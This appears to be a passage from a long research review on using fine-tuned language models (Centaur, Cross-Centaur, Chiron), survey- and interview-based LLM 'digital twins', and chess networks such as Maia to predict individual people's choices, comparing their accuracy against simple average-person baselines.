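Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two slot machines. The first machine is better until trial 50, when the odds reverse without warning, and the person switches once, at trial 56. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But the same rule would never switch if it were used to simulate a whole session, with each prediction taken as the next choice.

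Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task of this kind, in which two machines paid out 80% and 20% of the time and the rates swapped halfway through. Centaur predicted single choices better than Llama did, but when it made the choices itself, it showed only a weak reversal. In some sessions it stuck with the machine that had paid out more often at first, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's sessions looked more like normal learning. A simple learning program, not people, made the choices that the models had to predict, so the result is better evidence of Centaur's failure to adapt than of how well it predicts humans.

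Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the horizon task, this time with human data. Participants first make four choices as instructed, then have either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they can still profit from what they learn. The researchers found that Centaur predicted single choices about as well as a specialised model. But when it completed the task itself, it did not explore more with six free choices, and unlike people, it did not choose the better option more often as those six choices went on.

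Binz and colleagues had already simulated the horizon task and reached a conclusion more favourable to Centaur. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, a difference within the three-point margin they had set for equivalence. They also reported that Centaur and people did a similar amount of deliberate exploration. The scores are compatible with Namazova and colleagues' findings, since two players can earn the same total with different patterns of choices. The exploration results are harder to reconcile, though the two teams measured exploration differently.

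In a third test, participants sorted cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and had to notice when the rule changed. Centaur had not been trained on this task, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the task itself, it made far more errors than people did, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

### The dispute over prediction and explanation

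Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Many critics accept that it predicts well but object to this claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism for how people decide. The paper argues that the same method would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from humans.

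*Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) adds that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human thinking, and behaves wildly implausibly in response to absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. The paper also argues that Centaur has not been severely tested, meaning tested on the particular effects that could distinguish one psychological theory from another.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what caused it. A model might correctly predict that a woman will refuse a gamble and say she hates losing money, but she may instead have ignored the larger prize or found the gamble confusing. To support the model's explanation, researchers could describe the same outcomes as gains and check whether her choice changes as the explanation implies. They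 would also need to show that a model that invents reasons after the event would fail the same test.

Live Science asked Binz and his co-authors about a later critical study but had received no response by publication. Their original paper answers some of the objections. One objection is that Centaur would imitate anything, but they report a simulated game in which it had to predict other players. It was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% about artificial players with matched statistics, and human participants had shown the same pattern. This shows that Centaur's training gave it expectations about people, but not that the method would fail on non-human data. In Namazova and colleagues' reversal test, Centaur predicted a learning program better than Llama did.

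Binz and colleagues answer the charge that prediction is not explanation mainly with a case study in which Centaur helped them find a simple formula. Participants chose between two products after learning which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this suggestion into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three theories in the original study but much worse than Centaur.

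They then examined the ten choices where Centaur had the greatest advantage. In these, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was supported by a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. One counts all experts equally, and the other gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable.

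Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while only the two least reliable experts like product B. Counting experts equally gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, while the unequal weights give A 1 and B 0.375. The strict rule always favours B, but the new formula favours A if the unequal weights make up more than about 62% of the average. The new formula fitted the data as well as Centaur. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for DeepSeek-R1's rule.

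The case study shows that a model without a theory can help people find one. The formula does not yet meet Wang's standard for an explanation, because the researchers tested it on the same experiment that had suggested it, and another mental process might produce the same choices.

A correct prediction is useful for imitating a person even if nobody can explain it. An explanation becomes valuable when the situation is new, because someone who knows why the person made their past choices can work out which reasons still apply.

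### Cross-Centaur

For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected the linked data that Psych-101 lacks. They recruited 601 people online and used 12 tasks, three of each kind. The four kinds were bandit tasks, which test learning from rewards; tradeoff tasks, which involve risk or waiting for money; structure tasks, which involve learning categories, estimating quantities and judging similarity; and social tasks, which involve sharing and cooperation. Each person did all the tasks of two randomly assigned kinds, which took a median of 36 minutes.

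Cross-Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller language model than Llama 70B. Qwen3-8B was first fine-tuned on Psych-101, which produced a new version of Centaur, and then trained further on data from about 80% of the new participants. In each example from this second stage, the model received descriptions of two tasks and a person's record in the first, and learned to predict the same person's choices in the second.

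Asano and colleagues tested whether the personal record helped by comparing three inputs for participants the model had not trained on: the person's own history, another participant's history, and no history. The probabilities in this table are again converted from the loss.

| Kind of target task | Own history | Another person's history | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.774 (46.1%) | 0.798 (45.0%) | 0.810 (44.5%) |
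| Tradeoff | 0.790 (45.4%) | 0.858 (42.4%) | 0.889 (41.1%) |
| Structure | 0.780 (45.8%) | 0.786 (45.6%) | 0.804 (44.8%) |
| Social | 1.065 (34.5%) | 1.119 (32.7%) | 1.125 (32.5%) |

On tradeoff tasks, the right history raised the typical probability of the person's actual answer by 3.0 percentage points compared with the wrong one. Even the wrong history was 1.3 points better than none, perhaps because it shows how people generally behave in such experiments. Comparing the right history only with no history would therefore have overstated the value of knowing the individual. (These averages are over tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces, so a longer answer can count more than once.)

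When the model predicts each choice, it has the person's earlier choices in the target task, even if it has no history from another task. The gains in the table show how much the other task's history improves predictions beyond that. They might be larger for the first few choices, when the model has little data on the person from the target task.

The table also combines histories from the same task, another task of the same kind, and a different kind of task. Asano and colleagues report these cases separately in an appendix, and the differences between them are large. The next table shows how much the loss rose when someone else's history replaced the person's own.

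| Kind of target task | History from the same task | From another task of the same kind | From a different kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Tradeoff | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

For tradeoff tasks, giving the model the right person's history made that person's actual answers about 14% more probable under the model if the history came from the same task, 8% if it came from a similar task, and 0.2% if it came from a different kind of task. A record of how someone learns from rewards or shares money was therefore almost useless for predicting how they would handle risk or delay. This agrees with Frey and colleagues' finding that behavioural tasks barely correlate with each other.

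Asano and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion, partly because Cross-Centaur outperformed their version of Centaur even when the history came from a different kind of task. But Cross-Centaur had also trained on the target tasks with hundreds of other people, so its advantage may come from having learned how people typically behave in them. The swap test rules out this explanation by using the same model throughout, and it detected almost no personal information when the histories came from a different kind of task.

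They also trained a small network to guess from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a person's history, whether the person would score above or below the median on a trait such as willingness to take risks. For tradeoff tasks, the guesses were right 75% of the time with a history from a similar task, but only 48% of the time with one from a different kind of task, which is no better than chance. With a history from a different kind of task, accuracy reached 63% for structure tasks and 61% for bandit tasks, so the internal states may contain some information about the person that does little to improve the model's predictions.

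The gains were smaller again on tasks that Asano and colleagues had left out of the second stage of training. Cross-Centaur did better than their version of Centaur on nine of the 12 tasks and worse on three, and the loss improved by an average of only 0.006. On one-off choices between gambles, the task most like the prediction contest, the loss rose from 0.505 to 0.520, which lowered the typical probability given to the person's actual choice from 60.4% to 59.5%. Training the model on how people's behaviour in some tasks relates to their behaviour in others thus did little to improve its predictions on tasks left out of that stage.

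Cross-Centaur also underestimates how much people differ. In the two-armed bandit task, Asano and colleagues compared the points people lost by not choosing the best option with the losses implied by the model's predictions. The correlation across people was 0.84, so the model ranked people well, but the predicted losses varied less than the real ones.

### Chiron

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on more varied data. Chiron is based on Qwen3.6, a newer and larger model from the same family as the one behind Cross-Centaur. The training and test data contain 288,307 records of people, 1,411,750 answers or choices, and 99,953 scores on psychological scales. Some of the records are synthetic.

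Chiron learns three things at once. It predicts a person's missing answers from the rest of their record, estimates their scores on 109 characteristics such as anxiety and conscientiousness, and generates groups of answers whose averages and spreads match published experiments. Ye and colleagues combine the errors on these tasks into one total:

total loss = prediction loss + 8 × measurement loss + population loss

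The measurement part is meant to make the model organise a messy record into stable traits that help with prediction. In a test with invented people, Ye and colleagues changed three habits in a person's notes, one at a time, from disorganised to organised. Chiron's prediction of how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records rose steadily from 2.3 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The base model's prediction stayed near 1 until the last change, then jumped to almost 5. The test shows that Chiron responds sensibly to personal information, but not whether its predictions are right, because the people were invented.

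Chiron correctly predicted an average of 50.4% of withheld answers across 29 datasets of real records. Three leading general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. Ye and colleagues report an improvement of up to 28.4%, which is the relative gain over the weakest of the three. The gain over the strongest is about 21%, or 8.6 percentage points.

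Of the 29 sets, 23 consist of questionnaires and attitude surveys, although the paper's title uses the word "behaviour". In five others, the task is to identify facts about the writers of essays or posts, such as a mental-health condition. The last set is based on blogs. A language model extracted the writers' habits from the blogs and turned some of them into multiple-choice questions. In most cases Chiron therefore uses some of a person's answers to predict others from the same questionnaire, much as digital twins do with survey data.

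Chiron's advantage shrank on four questionnaires that Ye and colleagues had left out of its prediction training. It scored 39.1%, while the four comparison models, including the base model, scored between 31.2% and 37.0%. Chiron had already learned to estimate trait scores from three of these questionnaires, so not all of them were new to it.

Some of Chiron's lead may come from patterns in how people in general answer these questionnaires. Comparing it with the average-person baseline, or swapping records as Asano and colleagues did, would show how much of the 8.6 points comes from information about the individual.

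Chiron also makes people look too similar, though less so than the general-purpose models. When it estimated personality from people's Reddit posts, its scores varied 57% as much as the people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 38% to 41% for the three leading models.

### What this means for the contest result

In the gambling contest, no team used a target's other choices well enough to beat the average of other people's choices. Cross-Centaur shows that such choices do contain useful information. With everything else held constant, the target's own history gave better predictions than a stranger's, including when it came from a different task of the same kind. The gain on tradeoff tasks was typically about three points, which is modest and similar to what Chen and colleagues found with a different measure and simpler gambles.

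The results do not contradict the contest, because the two studies used different comparisons. Contest entrants had to beat the average-person baseline, and a model that predicts better with the right history than with the wrong one can still do worse than that baseline. Cross-Centaur's gain on tradeoff tasks may also have come mainly from the tasks about waiting for money or drawing cards, where people may have more consistent habits than they do with abstract gambles.

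Centaur's results do little to change the contest finding, because its input included choices from the same task it was predicting. Chiron's reported lead also does little to change it, because the lead was measured against general-purpose models, not the average-person baseline. A direct test would be to train a model like Cross-Centaur on the contest's public data, give it each target's 25 visible problems, and see whether it beats that baseline on the five hidden ones.

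## Language-model copies built from interviews and questionnaires

Cross-Centaur and Chiron learned from thousands of people's records before they predicted anyone new. A digital twin usually needs no such training, because a general-purpose language model reads the person's data along with each new question. The data are mostly what people say about themselves, so they can include beliefs and life events that a record of gambles lacks.

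### How a digital twin is made

The most widely used public dataset is *Twin-2K-500*, for which 2,058 Americans each spent about two and a half hours in total answering more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. To make a twin, Peng and colleagues write out one participant's questions and answers as text, about 128,000 characters long. They add a new question and an instruction to answer it as this person would, and send everything to the model. A program checks that the reply has the right form, such as a whole number from 1 to 7, and queries the model again if it does not. The model's weights stay the same, so the twins differ only in the text of their prompts.

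Some researchers shorten a person's record before giving it to the model, which saves money but can lose detail. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) describe a woman who was asked whether she gets annoyed when others take up her attention. She chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six points. The summary included only that she does not get annoyed, which would also fit a milder answer. When Kinzinger and Hartmann used each person's full record, all three models predicted more accurately from the original questions and answers than from summaries. Peng and colleagues' shorter version worked about as well as the full text, perhaps because it kept exact scores.

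### Two-hour interviews

*LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, describes language-model copies of 1,052 Americans. Each participant spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script from an existing research project and added follow-up questions. The script covered people's life stories, families, work and views on society.

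Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The revised version first used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Normalised accuracy on the GSS was 83% for twins built from interviews, 82% for those built from survey answers and 86% for those built from both. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age, race and political ideology, reached 74%. In November 2026, Park and colleagues replaced these results with new ones from Claude Opus 5.5.

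| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answer two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first. Completeness here is the share of the gap that the model closes between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and how consistently participants repeated their own answers.

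Always predicting the most common answer gives a normalised accuracy of 75%. Using the interview and survey answers together raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over that baseline. No team in the gambling contest beat the average-person baseline, so this gain is strong evidence that a language model can use personal information.

Removing a random 80% of the interview transcript lowered the twins' accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the conversation contained most of what the model could use. Replacing the full transcript with bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking, lowered accuracy to 68.7%. Most of the useful information was therefore in the facts and opinions.

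Personal data also improved predictions of personality. Park and colleagues scored five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The demographic twins had a mean absolute error of 0.65, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone, although their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' scores. Twins built from both interviews and surveys lowered the error to 0.47, about halfway to 0.30, which is how much participants' own scores changed on average over two weeks.

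In the games, however, a two-hour interview and a long questionnaire did not make the predictions more accurate. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 for predicting the sample mean, 0.27 for demographic twins, 0.28 for interview twins and 0.29 for twins with both interview and questionnaire data. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions, so there was room for improvement.

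The sample mean was a weak baseline here. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on participants' responses, including those from the games. It gave nearly everyone the same answer, and its error was only 0.24. A single well-chosen prediction for everybody would therefore have been more accurate than any of the prompted twins.

### The Columbia mega-study

The GSS covers familiar subjects, some of which had already come up in the interviews. Peng and colleagues wanted to test twins on new material. Their mega-study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, combined 19 preregistered studies, for which they fixed the measures in advance. They invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants back, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a job. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, then answered the same questions.

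| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The correlation of 0.080 without personal data arises because participants saw different versions of some questions.)

The full record improved accuracy by 0.014 compared with no personal data, and its advantage over the 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. It improved the ranking of people more than it improved accuracy. On a question about feeling a lack of control, for example, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. That question was exceptional, though. A typical correlation was 0.197, which means the predictions account for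 about 4% of the differences between people.

Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini, and Centaur, which did worse than the GPT models. The best correlation from any set-up was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off.

The twins' weak results could mean that the model used the 500 answers badly, or that the answers contain little information about these outcomes. To find out which, Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning model, XGBoost, separately for each outcome. It received the same 500 answers, but it could also learn from other participants' responses to the question it had to predict. Even when trained on 650 people, its correlation was below 0.29. The twins matched an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, without training on anyone's response to the question. XGBoost's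 weak results suggest that much of the problem is how little information the answers contain about these outcomes.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which twins differ systematically from people. One, which they call insufficient individuation, includes under-dispersion, meaning that twins' answers vary less than people's. This was true of 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues calculate that the typical spread of twins' answers was 63% of the spread of people's. At that ratio, if most people's answers fell within 20 points of the average on a 100-point scale, most twins' answers would fall within about 13.

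The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model without personal data (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). This comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, because people do not repeat their own answers exactly, so part of the second distance is unavoidable. Park and colleagues ran a similar test on the GSS and also measured how often people repeated their own answers, which was 80% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with the people they represented 73% of the time and with the model without personal data 64% of the time. A detailed record can therefore bring a twin closer to the person than to the model without personal data when the questions are close to what the record covers.

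Stereotyping means relying too heavily on demographic facts. In the mega-study, the answers of twins with the full record were only 0.132 away from those of twins with demographics alone, about half their distance from the real people's answers. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that when a model received only a demographic and political profile, its answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Unlike many real Republicans, a simulated Republican follows the party line on almost everything.

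Peng and colleagues call differences in accuracy between groups "representation bias". Their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Some of this may be due to differences in how consistently people answer, rather than to the model. Park and colleagues found that participants' consistency when answering the same questions again differed between education groups by 3.5 percentage points, more than the 2.7-point gap in the accuracy of their best twins. The mega-study's comparison of groups does not adjust for such differences.

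The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. They were more favorable to hiring algorithms than their human counterparts' answers and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. They also expressed more willingness to pay taxes for better health care and more trust in people. Peng and colleagues suggest that these biases could come from the model's training text, later training on human feedback or the developer's standing instructions.

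The last distortion is hyper-rationality, in which twins make fewer mistakes than people and know more facts. In one task from *Twin-2K-500*, always guessing the more likely outcome produces the most correct guesses, and about 30% of people do this. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reran the task with six other language models, and all six used this strategy. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine because they would rather accept a larger risk than cause harm by acting. Five of the six models had refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%.

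Testing twins on famous experiments can hide this distortion. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly preferred the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model had learned the classic result from its training text. So when a twin reproduces a well-known human error in a famous experiment, that is weak evidence that it would do so elsewhere.

### Averages, lasting differences and noise

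*Twin-2K-500* reported a much more favourable result from an earlier test. It held out 88 questions in 17 tasks, which participants answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. The twins' accuracy was 88% of participants' consistency with their own earlier answers.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this test and added the average-person baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average of other people's answers. The baseline scored 75.56%, the twins scored 72.65%, and people repeating their own answers scored 81.63%. Relative to that repeat score, the baseline reached 92.6% and the twins 89.0%. The baseline also beat the language model in three other datasets, by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

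Ahn and colleagues then asked how much of a person's difference from the average answer anyone could predict. Using the repeated questions, they split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person part + person-by-item part + noise

The person part is someone's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The person-by-item part is their lasting reaction to one question. Suppose the average answer to a question about jazz is 60 on a 100-point scale. Maria tends to answer everything 5 points higher than other people, and she likes jazz enough to add another 10. If she answers 78 today, the remaining 3 points are noise.

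| Part of people's differences from the average answer | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Person | 6.4% |
| Person-by-item | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two lasting parts add up to 61.2%, the most that any predictor could explain. The twins explained 5.28%. A person's own earlier answer to the same question would explain about 37%, the square of the 0.612 correlation between the two sets of answers after removing the averages. This figure is below the maximum because the earlier answer contains noise.

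Nearly all of what is predictable about a person is in the person-by-item part, meaning how that person's answer to a particular question differs from what their general tendencies and other people's answers would suggest. This explains why long descriptions help so little. Knowing that Maria is outgoing, careful with money and generally positive barely helps predict what she thinks of jazz. The twins recovered about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of it.

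The twins did much better on questions where their records covered related subjects. On ten questions about support for policies, they recovered person-by-item differences that accounted for 13.4% of the variance, compared with 0.4% on the other 29 questions in the analysis. Lasting individual reactions were about equally large in both sets, so smaller differences between people don't explain the gap.

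Ahn and colleagues also used ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to predict the differences from the same records. Unlike the twins, the regression was trained on other people's answers to each question. It explained 15.35% of the variance in *Twin-2K-500* and 9.00% in the mega-study, compared with 5.28% and 4.44% for the twins. The records therefore contain more information than the twins used, but the regression still left at least three-quarters of the predictable variance unexplained.

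Fine-tuning made the twins look more realistic but did not make them better copies of the participants. In the mega-study, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the typical spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item differences it recovered fell from 4.31% to 1.71% of the variance. The extra variety came mostly from the fine-tuned model assigning unusual answers to people who had not given them.

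Training on other studies did not help either. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. The better of its two versions explained 3.65% of individual differences in those experiments. In 40 new experiments it explained only 1.83%, almost the same as the 1.77% for GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training.

The average-person baseline requires other people's answers to the same question. For a new question, a twin that scores slightly below that baseline may still be the best predictor available, but its answer would be useful mainly as an estimate of what people in general would say.

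### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement between Park and colleagues and the mega-study by Peng and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. Park and colleagues report normalised accuracy and correlations across questions, while Peng and colleagues report correlations across people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* applied both kinds of correlation to the same twins. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks those across people were no better than chance.

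Park and colleagues' best twins beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points, whereas using the full record in Peng and colleagues' mega-study gained only 1.4 points over using no personal data. The mega-study's accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, which shrinks such gaps, but this does not explain its weak correlations.

A more important difference is how much the personal data overlaps with the test. Park and colleagues' survey twins received all of a person's GSS answers except the one being predicted. For the interview twins, the researchers compared every interview question with every GSS question and dropped 27 GSS questions that were nearly the same. Accuracy was 68.85% in the original version, which included those questions, and 65.67% in the GPT-4o analysis without them.

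Some less obvious overlap remains. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and provide a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are a legitimate use of personal data, but they show careful reading of a biography rather than an ability to foresee decisions. Outsiders cannot check the overlap because the interviews are private, and three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour.

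The mega-study included some published experiments and many questions and tasks that were new to both the participants and the model. The closest equivalent in Park and colleagues' study is the set of games, because participants had to make decisions instead of describing themselves. In the games, too, predictions based on a richer record of the person were no better than those based on demographics. Although their headline results seem further apart, both studies found that personal data helped little when the test went beyond what the data covered.

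### Twins from long-running panels

Researchers can test this explanation with two long-running European surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has questioned the same households repeatedly since 1984. They built language-model copies of 500 people, using up to 766 answers from each person, and tested the copies on 183 other questions from the same data. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the correlation in the mega-study.

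The researchers suggest that answers to the panel's questions contain more information about individuals than answers to those in *Twin-2K-500*. The way they chose the test questions may matter more. They removed near-duplicates and then split the questions at random, so someone's answers about work, housing or migration could help to predict their other answers on the same subject. Only 3.8% of the test questions were about attitudes, values and personality. Many of the rest were about people's circumstances, which tend to be related. For example, someone who came to Germany as a refugee will answer many questions about language, income and family differently from most people.

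In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with a Dutch panel, using answers from before 2023 to predict answers from 2023 onwards. In one of their two tasks, the earlier answers came from one-off surveys on various topics and the later ones from the panel's regular questionnaires. Predictions were best where most people answer alike and worst for people with rare patterns of answers, for whom an accurate copy matters most.

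The table compares the four studies, using the same model throughout each row.

| Study | Relation between the record and the test | No personal data | Demographics | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Interview and other answers from the same survey | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Other questions from the same panel data | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | Earlier surveys on other topics | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |
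| Peng and colleagues | New studies across many topics | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

The rows use different scoring rules and models, so their absolute scores are not comparable. Park and colleagues' first figure also comes from predicting the most common human answer, while the others come from a model with no description of the person. But the gain from adding the full record to the demographic facts shrinks down the table, from 12.4 points to 5.6, 2.4 and 0.2. With only four studies this could be a coincidence, though it is what we would expect from Ahn and colleagues' person-by-item result. It also fits the result for Cross-Centaur, which gained almost nothing from a person's record in a different kind of task.

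Two other papers from 2026 show similar limits. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* builds a description of each person for a specific task and tests this method on new people and new products. Its conclusion covers only predictions within a single task about prices. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* had models estimate people's personalities from their writing. Many of the estimates were close to what the model would estimate for anyone, and GPT-4 gave convincing individual results only for some traits.

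### What survey answers leave out

Almost all these tests compare a twin's answers with the person's own answers to questions that weren't used to build the twin. A perfect score would mean the twin describes the person as they describe themselves. If someone sincerely but wrongly says they would report a colleague's fraud, an accurate twin will say so too, and its answer will count as correct.

Self-descriptions are particularly unreliable when one answer sounds better than another. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations between participants and their language-model twins on such questions, and the twins seemed to favour the respectable answer more than the participants did. The twins also reported using Netflix and TikTok less. A model built from self-descriptions could therefore reproduce a person's flattering view of themselves and exaggerate it.

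Surveys also provide little information about how a person's behaviour changes with the circumstances. Park and colleagues suggest this partly explains the poor results on the games, since interviews may reveal people's values but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity most among people who were otherwise fairly selfish. Two people might therefore describe themselves as generous in almost the same words, even though one gives anonymously and the other gives only when watched.

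A questionnaire could ask about this directly, and Park and colleagues propose adding hypothetical choices about dividing money. Those answers would still rely on what people say they would do. They also suggest adding observed behaviour, such as a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with their consent.

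## Records of what people do outside the laboratory

Other researchers have tested predictions against records of chess moves, clicks in online shops, votes by US Supreme Court justices and the course of people's lives.

### Chess players of a given strength

The chess website Lichess publishes its users' games with the players' ratings and the time left on their clocks. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

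*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Maia's design comes from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Each Maia network instead learned from 12 million human games to predict the next move, good or bad. Each network's games came from a single rating level, and the levels ranged from 1100 to 1900. When the researchers let the networks calculate ahead, as chess programs normally do, their predictions became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

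The usual score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. The researchers left out opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Maia's accuracy peaked at 52.9%. Stockfish, a leading chess program, matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, and the best version of Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, reached 46%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on. Weaker players therefore have predictable habits of their own, rather than playing strong chess with random mistakes.

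Maia in effect estimates the average-person baseline for players of a given strength. Counting other people's moves wouldn't give that baseline, because most positions occur only once. The estimates have improved. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that on 884,049 positions, accuracy was 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for its successor Maia-2 and 57.1% for their new model, Maia-3.

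Information about the current game also helps. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a model that predicted the player's move correctly 47.6% of the time from only the position and the players' ratings. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. Most of the benefit of the earlier moves came from the latest few, since cutting them from 20 to five lowered the full model's accuracy only to 54.0%. The player's actual move was among the model's five most probable moves 91% of the time, so most of the remaining uncertainty is between a few plausible moves.

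*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compared a clock-aware model with Maia-3 on games from May 2026. The clock-aware model scored 57.9% and Maia-3 scored 57.5% under Maia-3's own test conditions, which exclude moves made in a hurry. The clock-aware model led by 4.9 percentage points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left.

### Models of one player

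In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a personal model for each of 400 players by further training a general Maia network on that player's games. Each player had played at least 20,000 games. On held-out games, the personal models predicted the players' moves with an average accuracy 4 to 5 percentage points higher than the best general Maia. They also tested the method on players with fewer games to see how much data it needs.

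| Games played | General Maia nearest in rating | Personal model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

With 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the general one, probably because it had learned accidental details of those games.

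The researchers also ran every personal model on the other players' games. Given 100 games by an unknown player, they picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. That model belonged to the right player about 95% of the time, even when they left out the opening moves, so the personal models had learned something specific to each person.

Identifying a player from many moves is much easier than predicting each move. Suppose a model of the right player predicts 55% of the moves correctly and a model of another player predicts 50%. Over 4,000 moves, or roughly 100 games, the right player's model makes 200 more correct predictions. If errors are independent, chance typically changes that gap by only about 45, so the right model will almost always beat any particular wrong one, even though it mispredicts 45% of the moves.

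Few people leave enough data for this method. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess users have played that many. The paper introduces Maia4All, which first learns a list of numbers for each of many frequent players, much like the lists in a factorization machine. For a new player, it finds the frequent players with the most similar style, averages their lists and adjusts the result to fit the new player's own moves. With only 20 games per player, its accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Using 500 games per player raised accuracy by only half a point, to 53.7%.

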